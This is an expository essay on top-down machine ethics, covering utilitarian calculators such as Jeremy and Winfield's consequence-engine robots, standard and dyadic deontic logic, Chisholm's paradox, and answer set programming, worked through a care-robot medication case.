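# Top-down machine ethics: encoding ethical theories as rules and logics

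## The idea of programming an ethical theory, and the tools it uses

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In the top-down approach, they take an existing ethical theory or set of rules, write it as a calculation or in a formal logic, and have the machine derive its moral verdicts from the result. An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses actions. *Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, sets the goal as agents that act "as if they are moral agents", which leaves open whether such machines understand or feel anything.

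The subject is also narrower than the ethics of technology in general. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. James Moor further distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents, a distinction most of the literature has adopted. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent. It pays out the right sum because its programmers wrote it to be accurate, but nothing in the program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent has moral principles in its program and reasons from them, much as a chess program uses the rules of chess to work out legal moves. Top-down machines are explicit ethical agents.

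The main alternative is to have the machine learn moral judgment from examples, which researchers call the bottom-up approach. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) trace the division between top-down and bottom-up approaches to a 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Wallach and Allen later wrote a book on the same questions, *Moral Machines* (2009). A well-known bottom-up system is Delphi, a 2021 language model trained on a large collection of human judgments about everyday situations. It often matched people's answers, but users found that they could change its verdict by rewording the question. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues compare the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches. Training needs no finished moral theory, but it does need examples with agreed answers, and even moral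 philosophers disagree. The trained system may also be unable to explain its choices. Explicit rules allow engineers, at least in principle, to prove that the reasoning works as intended, but moral rules are often vague and sometimes conflict, and nobody has fully formalized common-sense morality. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches, for instance by learning from cases how much weight to give each of several stated duties.

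### From Asimov's laws to a research field

The best-known rules for robots come from a 1942 short story in which Isaac Asimov gave them three laws in strict order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Gips (1991) rejected these as "laws for slaves" in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a workshop talk published as a book chapter in 1995. Gips wanted robots that behave more like ethical people, and so turned to the theories philosophers had written for people.

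Gips considers how a programmer might implement each candidate theory, but the paper contains no working program. Theories that judge an act by its consequences look the most scientific, but they require someone to measure happiness or well-being in units that can be added up across people. Theories built on rules and duties seemed more promising to Gips, though resolving conflicts between obligations would be the hard part. Gips also expected the work to benefit philosophy, because even book-length ethical systems often turn out to be too loosely specified to program, and trying to program them shows where they need more detail.

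A community formed around the question in autumn 2005, when AAAI, an American association for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on machine ethics. The table of contents (AAAI 2005) lists work on a utilitarian mobile robot, deontological (duty-based) machine ethics, and mechanized deontic logic, the logic of obligation. It also lists work on statistics and on computer models of reasoning from cases, so the field included the learning approach from the beginning.

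Fifteen years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight publication databases, followed up the references, and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, including both top-down and bottom-up designs. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, cover more of the field but don't claim to be exhaustive. They sort top-down systems mainly by whether they represent the theory as logic or as numerical values attached to actions and outcomes. Their table lists some two dozen logic-based works and five based on numbers. These proportions are a little misleading, because many of the logical proposals stop at a formalization or a partial implementation, while the numerical designs more readily yield a working prototype. Surveys also differ in how they define the field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, note that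 reviews of the work before 2020 tend to leave out agents that learn by reward and punishment.

### A care robot, and the design these machines share

We can compare the designs using one small case. A care robot offers a patient her evening dose of medication. She declines and asks the robot not to tell the nurse. The robot can keep silent, remind her in an hour, or tell the nurse.

The invented case is close to real work. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) opens with the expectation that hospitals will deploy robots to administer medications. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a working demonstration by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson on Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, typically a physician, enters when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow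 from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit to expect, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these inputs to compute how far each available action satisfies or violates three duties: to do the patient good, to prevent harm, and to respect her choice. These levels change over time, and at some point reminding her becomes preferable to not reminding her. The robot e-mails the overseer only when she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The system is a hybrid, because a learning program extracted the principle for ranking the duties from cases that people had judged. The invented case is harder because its patient asks for secrecy, which no patient in the demonstration does.

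Gips listed four things a robot needs in order to reason about consequences: a description of the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would bring about, and a way to evaluate the result. With a little widening, so that it also fits theories that do not look only at results, the list describes nearly every top-down machine:

1. **Description.** The machine holds a set of statements about the situation: the patient is an adult, she has declined the dose, she has asked for confidence, a missed dose carries such-and-such a risk.
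2. **Options.** It holds or generates a list of available actions, here silence, a reminder, or a report to the nurse. Many theories also need a forecast of what each would lead to.
3. **Theory.** Programmers have encoded an ethical theory, as a formula for scoring outcomes or as rules in a logic.
4. **Derivation.** A program applies the third item to the first two, by arithmetic or by logical inference.
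5. **Verdict.** The output is a ranking of the options, or a label on each: permitted, forbidden, obligatory.

Fisher and colleagues report a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that formalizes the last step by treating the practical content of a moral theory as a function. Given a set X of available options, the function returns a subset R(X) of morally permissible ones. In the care case, X is {silence, remind, tell}. If R(X) has a single member, that act is obligatory. If it has more than one, the robot may choose among them on other grounds, such as battery life. If it is empty, the encoded theory permits none of the robot's options. Two theories can yield the same function and differ only in why they permit those acts. The seminar left open whether a machine needs the right reasons as well as the right acts.

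Gips considered evaluation the properly ethical component, though he thought prediction was extremely difficult too. Describing the situation is similarly difficult, because someone or something has to decide which of the countless facts about the ward to include. This difficulty is related to the frame problem in philosophy and AI.

Three families of theory supply most of the material for step 3. Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest total well-being among those available. Gips writes the general shape of such theories as a weighted sum,

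Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where pᵢ is the well-being of person i in the resulting situation and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. The utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. An egoist sets the weight for himself at 1 and everyone else's at 0, so with one changed line of code the same program would serve a quite different morality. For the care robot, the calculation would take in the patient's health, her annoyance or relief, the nurse's workload, and perhaps the trust of other patients who hear what happened.

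Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, starts from the principle on which someone acts, which Kant called a maxim. A maxim states the act, its purpose and, on some accounts, the circumstances. The universal law test checks whether someone could will the maxim, without contradiction, in a world where everyone acts on it. The standard example is making a promise you intend to break. If everyone did this, nobody would believe promises, so the false promise could not achieve its purpose. Because the test applies to maxims, a Kantian care robot would have to represent its reason for keeping silent as well as the act itself.

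More everyday duty-based theories list several obligations. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that duties such as keeping promises and doing good are prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) relate this to the distinction engineers already make between hard constraints, which a program never violates, and soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Absolute duties are hard constraints, and prima facie duties are soft ones. The care robot has at least a duty to respect the patient's confidence and a duty to protect her health, and a list of duties alone does not settle which one gives way.

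### Logic, possible worlds and the programs that use them

Utilitarian machines need mostly arithmetic, but machines based on other ethical theories need a language for stating rules and drawing conclusions from them, which formal logic provides.

The simplest such language is propositional logic. It uses letters for whole statements and joins them with a few connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Let D stand for "the patient declines a dose", C for "the patient asks for confidence" and T for "the robot tells the nurse". A hospital might want two rules:

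D → T (if she declines a dose, the robot tells the nurse)

C → ¬T (if she asks for confidence, the robot does not tell the nurse)

Propositional logic cannot look inside a statement, so a ward with forty patients would need forty copies of each rule. First-order logic removes this limit. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The second rule becomes

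∀x ∀i ((Patient(x) ∧ Confides(x, i)) → ¬Reveals(robot, i)),

which covers every patient x and every piece of information i, including patients admitted next week.

Neither language has a way to express that something must be so, could be so, or ought to be so. Modal logic adds operators for this, usually written □ and ◇, and defines them using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every statement is either true or false. It need not actually exist. A model in modal logic consists of a set of worlds, a relation that fixes which worlds are accessible from which, and a record of the basic statements that are true in each. □A is true at a world when A is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇A is true when A is true at one or more of them.

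Suppose four worlds are accessible from the moment the patient declines. In the first, the robot keeps silent and she skips the dose. In the second, it reminds her and she takes it. In the third, it reminds her and she refuses again. In the fourth, it tells the nurse, who persuades her to take it. "Possibly the nurse finds out" is true because of the fourth world. "Necessarily the patient takes her dose" is false because of the first and third. The meaning of the operators depends on which worlds are accessible. If the accessible worlds are those compatible with what the robot knows, □ means "the robot knows that". If they are the worlds in which everyone does as they should, □ means "it is obligatory that", and this reading is the starting point of deontic logic.

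A set of statements is consistent when some possible situation makes all of them true together. The two hospital rules are consistent, because four of the eight ways to make the three letters true or false satisfy both rules. In one of the four, for example, the patient declines without asking for confidence and the robot tells the nurse. But none of the eight satisfies both rules together with the facts of the evening, D and C. The rules were consistent when the designers wrote them, and the patient made them inconsistent with her situation by saying two ordinary things. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the rules and facts together also imply that the robot should wake the whole ward.

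Classical logic is also awkward for ethics because adding a fact never removes a conclusion, while moral rules mostly have exceptions. For example, a robot that has concluded it should keep a confidence may have to drop that conclusion when it learns that the medicine prevents seizures. Several of the systems in the survey by Zhong and colleagues therefore use nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

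This work uses two kinds of program, theorem provers and model finders. A theorem prover searches for or checks formal proofs. To find out whether ¬T follows from the rule C → ¬T and the fact C, a typical prover assumes the opposite, T, and looks for a contradiction. Here it finds one in a couple of steps, so ¬T follows. A model finder looks for a situation in which given sentences are all true. Finding one shows that the sentences are consistent. If the premises are true in that situation and a conclusion is false, it also shows that the conclusion does not follow from them. People who formalize ethical theories tend to want both programs, because a prover for first-order logic may search forever when no proof exists, whereas a single model can show that there is none.

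Finding a proof is much harder than checking an existing one, and some projects automate only the checking. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2012 system by Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor for a military robot under divine-command ethics, the view that right action consists in obeying God's commands. The system's logic let a computer check proofs but not find them. Bringsjord and Taylor acknowledged that the robot would need to find proofs to answer a question such as whether it may destroy a particular building. The care robot would also need to find a proof when the patient makes her request, since no one has already written one showing that it may keep silent.

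## Machines that add up benefit and harm

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early act-utilitarian advice program named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The program implements the hedonistic version of the theory, in which well-being means pleasure minus displeasure.

The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five descriptions of the effect on that person, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. Jeremy converts the descriptions into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all, since the theory counts them as equally right.

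Bentham also wanted to count how long a pleasure lasts, so the general formula has three factors:

Total net pleasure of an action = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone the action affects. Jeremy as built leaves out the duration.

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version might follow the theory better than people do. A program would calculate where people tend to estimate, and its programmer can make it impartial and have it consider every possible action. They conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as human beings "given the same data", but most of the difficulties lie in that condition.

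### The care robot's sums

In this example, the patient declines her evening dose and asks the robot not to tell the nurse. The numbers are invented, with intensities on Jeremy's scale and durations in days. If the robot stays silent, she feels mild relief for a day but has a 10% chance of becoming badly ill for ten days. Reminding her mildly annoys her and cuts that risk to 4%. Telling the nurse badly upsets the patient for a day and cuts the risk to 1%. The relief, annoyance and upset each have a probability of 0.9.

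| Option | Her reaction that day | Illness | Total | Total if the illness risks double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | +1 × 1 × 0.9 = +0.9 | −2 × 10 × 0.10 = −2.0 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| Reminder | −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | −2 × 10 × 0.04 = −0.8 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Telling the nurse | −2 × 1 × 0.9 = −1.8 | −2 × 10 × 0.01 = −0.2 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

With the first estimates, the robot keeps silent. If the illness risks are doubled, the ranking reverses and it tells the nurse. Its choice changes at one and a half times the original risks, where all three options total −2.1. If all three risks are scaled by the same factor, the reminder never totals more than both other options, although many nurses would probably try it first.

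Counting more people can change the result. Suppose the risks have doubled, and three other patients may hear that the robot passes on secrets. Each has a 50% chance of feeling mildly uneasy for a day. The score for telling the nurse then drops by another 1.5 to −3.7, and the reminder scores highest. So the result depends on which people the designer counts, as well as on the estimates for the patient herself.

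Jeremy itself would treat these risks as equal. Its lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a user would have to enter 10%, 4% and 1% all as "not very likely". The illness would then subtract 0.4 from each option's score, and the program would recommend silence whether or not the risks doubled.

### Robots that estimate the consequences themselves

Jeremy's user supplies every fact and forecast, which a robot acting alone would have to work out itself. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches how a household robot might do this, but reports no working robot. The first version would measure health instead of pleasure. Its user would wear a sensor that transmits heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would mop, make tea and wipe the kitchen counter, and would also watch for medical emergencies.

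The design has four modules. Two of them are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by conditional probabilities. One estimates the user's state of health, using figures such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. The other tracks hazards in the house, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor. A third module adds the robot's possible actions and puts a utility on each outcome, from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F scores −1000, and 104°F might score −800. The robot then prefers actions with high expected utility,

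EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s),

where a is an action, e the evidence from the sensors, s a possible outcome and U(s) its utility.

The fourth module plans ahead because one action affects the next. If the robot mops now, the floor will be wet when the user comes in for tea. The planner models the household as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them under each action, and a reward for each state. It then computes a policy, which gives the best action in every state. If the robot is unsure when to mop, it can ask the user whether she is going to the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

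The first Utilibot would hardly be a utilitarian, because it looks after one user. Cloos adds a second person and tools from game theory only in version 3.0. Before then, the robot never has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which is the part of utilitarianism that critics object to.

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested a working robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had to reach a goal on the far side. Robot H stood in for a human and headed straight for the hole, which it could not detect. A tracking system gave A the positions of H and the hole.

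A program called the consequence engine simulated about thirty actions open to A twice a second. Each simulation covered the next ten seconds and included both A's and H's movements. To keep up, the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop linked to the robot.

The paper explains the choice between actions with a simplified case, using a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

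| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is safest for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, which causes a slow collision but keeps the human out of the hole. Adding the two dangers together favors the same action, with a total of 8 compared with 10 or 20 for the alternatives, but the two methods can disagree. Under the rule, the robot would drive into the hole to reduce a human's danger from 4 to 3, while under a sum with equal weights it would not. Winfield's robot judges actions by their consequences, but it puts people strictly first, which a utilitarian sum does not do.

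When only H was in danger, A intercepted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In the 14 failures, A usually had time to save one of the two robots. It started towards one, detected the danger to the other, and turned, which used up the time it needed. The controller was stateless, meaning that it kept no record of its earlier actions, so it could switch targets every half second. The successes depended largely on noise, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the engine to flag one robot before the other.

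Winfield had left out a rule for breaking ties, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose one, and partly to test the robot on a balanced dilemma. A reader replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and then sticks to its choice. Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random, because a robot that chose again at random every half second would also dither.

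This case poses no problem for any moral theory. A utilitarian may be indifferent between H and H2, but saving either is far better than saving neither. The calculation failed because it compared the next moves one at a time and so missed what is lost by changing course. A planner like the one in Cloos's sketch compares whole sequences of actions and could include that loss, though the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of actions.

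The test setting was also simpler than a hospital ward. The researchers had programmed the hole into A's model of the world, and A could not respond to changes in its surroundings. A 2016 follow-up, *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the method to a humanoid robot, used a second humanoid to stand in for the person, and reported four experiments in which the robot could prevent harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give physical robots moral principles, their own and the Andersons'. Most other work was theoretical or ran in simulation.

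### Who supplies the numbers

In all three designs, people chose the values. Jeremy's user picks them from a menu, Cloos takes them from medical statistics and experts, and Winfield's team gave a slow collision an illustrative rating of 4.

A robot that maximizes expected utility can injure patients if its figures for benefit and harm are wrong, even if it calculates correctly. For example, Cloos counts a chewable aspirin among the harmless things the robot could give someone who is having a stroke. Aspirin can help if a clot caused the stroke, but it can make a bleeding stroke worse, and vital signs do not reliably distinguish the two.

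Better data would correct the aspirin entry, but the scores for how good or bad an outcome is are a harder problem. In the care case, scoring serious illness at −4 instead of −2 has the same effect as doubling its probability, so it too reverses the ranking. A hospital can use its records to check the probability, but not to decide whether ten days of illness should score −2 or −4. The formula also treats its factors as interchangeable, so a 10% chance of ten bad days counts the same as one bad day for certain. Simmons (1986) defends the pleasure-based theory in a doctoral thesis, *The Quantification of 'Happiness' in Utilitarianism*, but still finds the idea of maximizing satisfaction highly problematic and has to work out what the "intensity" of a pleasure means.

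Comparing happiness between people is harder still. A course text from Queensborough Community College lists as a problem for utilitarianism that one person's maximum happiness may not equal another's. Jeremy gives everyone the same scale from −2 to 2, which makes their ratings comparable only by convention. If one patient chooses "very displeasurable" for a cold meal and another reserves it for surgery without anaesthetic, the program counts the two ratings equally. The statistician I. J. Good described the problem before anyone built these machines. In *Ethical machines* (1986), he proposed that an ultra-intelligent machine might maximize expected utility, and he listed how to estimate utility between persons and how much weight to give future generations among the problems to solve first.

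Cloos's vital signs avoid part of the difficulty, since doctors apply roughly the same normal ranges to everyone. But health is only one part of well-being, and a patient who declines a medicine may care more about something else. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues that the need to state a theory formally favours a version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. That version can count the patient's refusal as a preference, but it still needs a way to weigh a strong preference of hers against a strong preference of the nurse's.

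Another complaint is that a utilitarian machine would have to know the future, and the usual reply is to appeal to expected utility. On one reading of the theory, the right act is the one that actually turns out best, which nobody can know beforehand. Critics add that no computer could work out all the consequences of every action, for everyone and for all time. Cloos answers that most utilitarians use the theory as a criterion of what makes an act right and do not require anyone to decide by applying it directly. A robot may use a separate procedure, such as choosing the action with the highest expected utility on the evidence it has.

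The reply addresses uncertainty about outcomes but not how to value them. Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, discusses a scene from the 2004 film *I, Robot* in which a robot saves the hero, who has a 45% chance of surviving, instead of a girl with an 11% chance. The hero thinks the robot chose wrongly, and Grau notes that a utilitarian might agree, since the girl probably had a longer and happier life ahead and more people who would mourn her. On the film's figures, expected utility favours trying to save the girl if saving her was worth a little over four times as much as saving him, but it doesn't help determine whether it was.

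### Whether a sum can respect rights

Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory behind Jeremy. They considered it consistent, complete and usable in practice, but concluded that it conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions because it allows people's rights to be violated whenever this raises the total. In some hypothetical cases, the theory permits killing one person to save five. Grau gives the familiar example of a doctor who takes the organs of a healthy but lonely and unhappy man to save five patients who would enjoy life more.

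A small change to the care case produces a milder version. In the original table, telling the nurse scores badly because it upsets the patient. Suppose the robot tells the nurse secretly, so the patient has only a 10% chance of finding out and being upset. The total becomes −2 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.4, the best score so far. The sum counts a broken confidence only for the distress it causes, so it favours breaking confidences discreetly. A utilitarian can add the risk that other patients find out and stop trusting the robot, but more secrecy reduces that risk too. Many people would say the patient has a claim to confidentiality even if nobody discovers the breach.

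Anderson and colleagues describe a patient who, because of long-standing religious beliefs, refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. They hold that the health worker must accept his decision, because he is a competent adult and it is his body. A sum of pleasures would instead justify another attempt to persuade him, even with a slim chance of success, since it would annoy him for only a few minutes and might save decades of his life. The same reasoning would justify the next attempt too.

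Grau separates two objections to utilitarianism that philosophers often raise together. The first concerns the person who acts. Bernard Williams argued that a man who saves his drowning wife should not first need an impartial reason for preferring her to a stranger, and that utilitarianism cuts people off from the commitments that make their lives their own. This objection has little force against robots, because designers can build them without such commitments. The second concerns the people affected by the action. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, treating one person's loss and another's gain as if both happened to a single individual. Building a robot without personal commitments does not protect the people whose interests it sacrifices, so Grau rejects robots that treat human beings as utilitarians would. Grau is more open to robots treating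 one another this way, if they can feel but have no individual identity.

Another reply is to distrust the intuitions. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* argues that writing a theory formally forces us to discard many of them, and that the discomfort of applying a theory is no reason to reject it when a machine will apply it. This is a fair answer to people who find utilitarianism too demanding to live by, but a weaker one to the patient with the religious objection, because he objects to what the machine does to him.

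Anderson and colleagues moved to theories with several duties. They kept a scale from −2 to +2 but used it to record how far an action satisfies or violates each duty. They decided that a sum with fixed weights was too crude to express how the duties relate. Other designers keep the utilitarian sum as one module in a larger system, where other rules can remove an option before the adding begins.

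Rule utilitarianism tries to protect rights within a utilitarian framework. *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart, 1973) distinguishes it from act utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian judges general rules by their consequences, then judges acts by the rules that pass. A hospital might compare a rule that its robot reports every missed dose with a rule that it keeps confidences unless a life is at risk. Under the first rule, patients may learn to hide missed doses, so the second rule could do more good over a year even if it does worse on a particular evening.

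Act utilitarians object that it makes little sense to follow a rule for the sake of well-being when breaking it would clearly produce more well-being. If the hospital writes in an exception for every such case, the rule recommends the same acts as adding up benefit and harm each time. But a hospital has reasons to keep the rule short, because staff can inspect a short rule in advance and the robot's estimates on the ward may be poor. The hospital would then add up the benefits and harms beforehand, and the robot would reason from the rule.

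## Logics of obligation and permission

A robot that follows a hospital's rules has to work out what it must do, what it may do and what it must not do. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Ernst Mally published an early system in 1926, but its axioms implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. The subject became an established branch of logic after 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled obligation on the logic of necessity.

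### Standard deontic logic

The best-studied system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It has one basic operator, O, and Op means "it ought to be that p". Two definitions then give permission and prohibition:

Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

SDL keeps all of propositional logic and adds two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
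- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If p ought to be, then its opposite is not also obligatory.
- **Necessitation:** if p is provable, then Op is provable too.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, such as "the patient takes her dose or she doesn't". This is odd but harmless, since nobody can violate such an obligation. The rule applies only to provable statements, so it does not make every fact obligatory. SDL has no axiom Op → p, because people break their obligations.

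The possible-worlds reading explains where the axioms come from. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everybody in them meets the given world's obligations. Op is true if p is true in all the acceptable worlds, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one. When the patient declines her dose, four worlds are open to the care robot. If the acceptable ones are the three in which it does not tell the nurse, then not telling the nurse is obligatory. Reminding the patient is permitted but not obligatory, because the robot reminds her in only two of the three.

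K holds on this reading because if p → q and p are both true in every acceptable world, so is q. D holds because SDL requires at least one acceptable world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true there. Without that requirement, everything would be obligatory in a world with no acceptable alternatives, because there would be no acceptable world in which any statement was false. D also makes a clash between two duties a contradiction in SDL.

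### Posting the letter or burning it

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross (not the W. D. Ross of the prima facie duties) published a simple objection to such logics in 1941. Let m stand for "I post the letter" and b for "I burn the letter". SDL allows this derivation:

1. m → (m ∨ b), a truth of propositional logic
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)), from 1 by necessitation
3. Om → O(m ∨ b), from 2 by K

So if I ought to post the letter, I ought to post it or burn it, and I could apparently meet this second obligation by burning it.

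A defender of SDL can reply that the original obligation to mail the letter, Om, still stands. Someone who burns the letter satisfies the derived obligation O(m ∨ b) but violates Om, so a robot that checks its plan against all its obligations will not burn it. The derivation becomes dangerous if a program passes each derived obligation to a planner as a separate task, because the planner might burn the letter if that is easier than mailing it.

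The same pattern of inference causes another problem. The obvious translation of "a nurse ought to help a patient who has fallen" is "it ought to be that the nurse helps and the patient has fallen", which implies that the patient ought to have fallen.

Permission has a related problem. If a supervisor tells the robot that it may remind the patient now or in an hour, the robot should conclude that it may do either. SDL doesn't support this conclusion. Adding the general axiom P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq) would support it, but SDL already proves Pp → P(p ∨ q) for any q, so permission to do one thing would then imply permission to do everything.

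### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm found a more serious problem in 1963. It concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has broken another obligation. Chisholm's example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that if Jones goes, he tells the neighbours to expect him.
3. If Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell the neighbours to expect him.
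4. Jones stays at home.

All four could easily be true together. But with g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", SDL derives a contradiction:

1. Og, from the first sentence
2. O(g → t), from the second
3. ¬g → O¬t, from the third
4. ¬g, from the fourth
5. Og → Ot, from 2 by K
6. Ot, from 1 and 5
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by D
9. Contradiction between 7 and 8

An obvious response is to blame the translation. It follows the English, where "ought" stands outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3, but ordinary speakers are rarely so careful about where they put the word. A translator could put the O in either place in each sentence, which gives four combinations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report what automated provers and model finders showed about each:

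| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies occur |

The redundancies arise because a conditional in classical logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell them" and "if he does not go, he tells them" are both true in all of them, and SDL makes both obligatory. The translation avoids the contradiction only by giving Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home.

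A hospital robot could easily face a case with this structure. It ought to deliver the evening dose. It ought to be that if it delivers the dose, it records the dose as given. If it does not deliver the dose, it ought not to record it as given. One evening a locked door prevents the delivery. A robot using SDL with the first translation would derive both that it ought to record the dose as given and that it ought not to. From that contradiction it could derive any other statement.

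### Obligations under a condition

SDL divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot represent some unacceptable worlds as better than others. Dyadic deontic logic ranks the worlds instead. Its formula O(A|B) means "A is obligatory, given B" and is true if A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. The best worlds where B holds are those at least as good as every other world where B holds. The unconditional OA becomes O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so all worlds are compared.

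Four kinds of world matter in Chisholm's case. This ranking fits his sentences:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

Jones goes in the best worlds overall, so O(g|⊤) is true. He tells them in the best worlds where he goes, so O(t|g) is true. He keeps quiet in the best worlds where he stays at home, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. The fourth sentence only requires the actual world to be in one of the bottom two rows. All four sentences are therefore true together. They are also independent, because changing the ranking or the actual world can make any one of them false while the other three stay true.

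The contradiction disappears because step 7 of the derivation fails in this logic, which does not infer from O(¬t|¬g) and the fact ¬g that Jones has an unconditional duty to keep quiet. O(t|⊤) is still true, since he tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall. A robot that has failed to deliver the dose is in the same position, with an unconditional obligation to record it as given and a conditional one not to. Its designers have to tell it to act on the obligation that takes into account everything it can no longer change. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this distinction into a version of dyadic logic with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes other proposed solutions that bring in time or agents and their actions.

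### Exceptions and answer set programming

A conditional obligation can also change when a fact is added to its condition. Let C be "the patient asks for confidence", S "the medicine prevents seizures" and T "the robot tells the nurse". A ranking can make both O(¬T|C) and O(T|C ∧ S) true, so the robot should ordinarily keep the secret but tell the nurse if the medicine prevents seizures.

But the ranking then has the strange consequence O(¬S|C), which means that if the patient asks for confidence, her medicine ought not to be a seizure medicine. If the medicine did prevent seizures in one of the best C-worlds, that world would also be among the best worlds where C and S both hold, and there the robot would have to both tell the nurse and not tell her. The ranking treats an exception to a rule as something regrettable, like a broken promise.

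Nonmonotonic rules represent exceptions more directly. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend them because ethical rules usually hold by default and tolerate exceptions. A common tool is answer set programming, in which programmers write rules of the form "conclude H if A is true and there is no reason to believe B". The care robot might have three:

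stay_silent ← confides, not excused

excused ← seizure_medicine

tell_nurse ← declines, excused

A program called a solver looks for sets of statements called answer sets. To test a candidate set, the solver deletes every rule that has "not" in front of a statement in the candidate. It then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and works out what follows from them. If the result is the candidate itself, the candidate is an answer set.

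Suppose the robot knows that the patient has declined the dose and asked for confidence. The candidate {declines, confides, stay_silent} passes the test because nothing in it excuses the robot. If the robot also learns the fact seizure_medicine, the second rule produces excused, which deletes the rule for staying silent, and the third rule produces tell_nurse. The new answer set no longer contains stay_silent, so learning a fact has removed one of the robot's duties.

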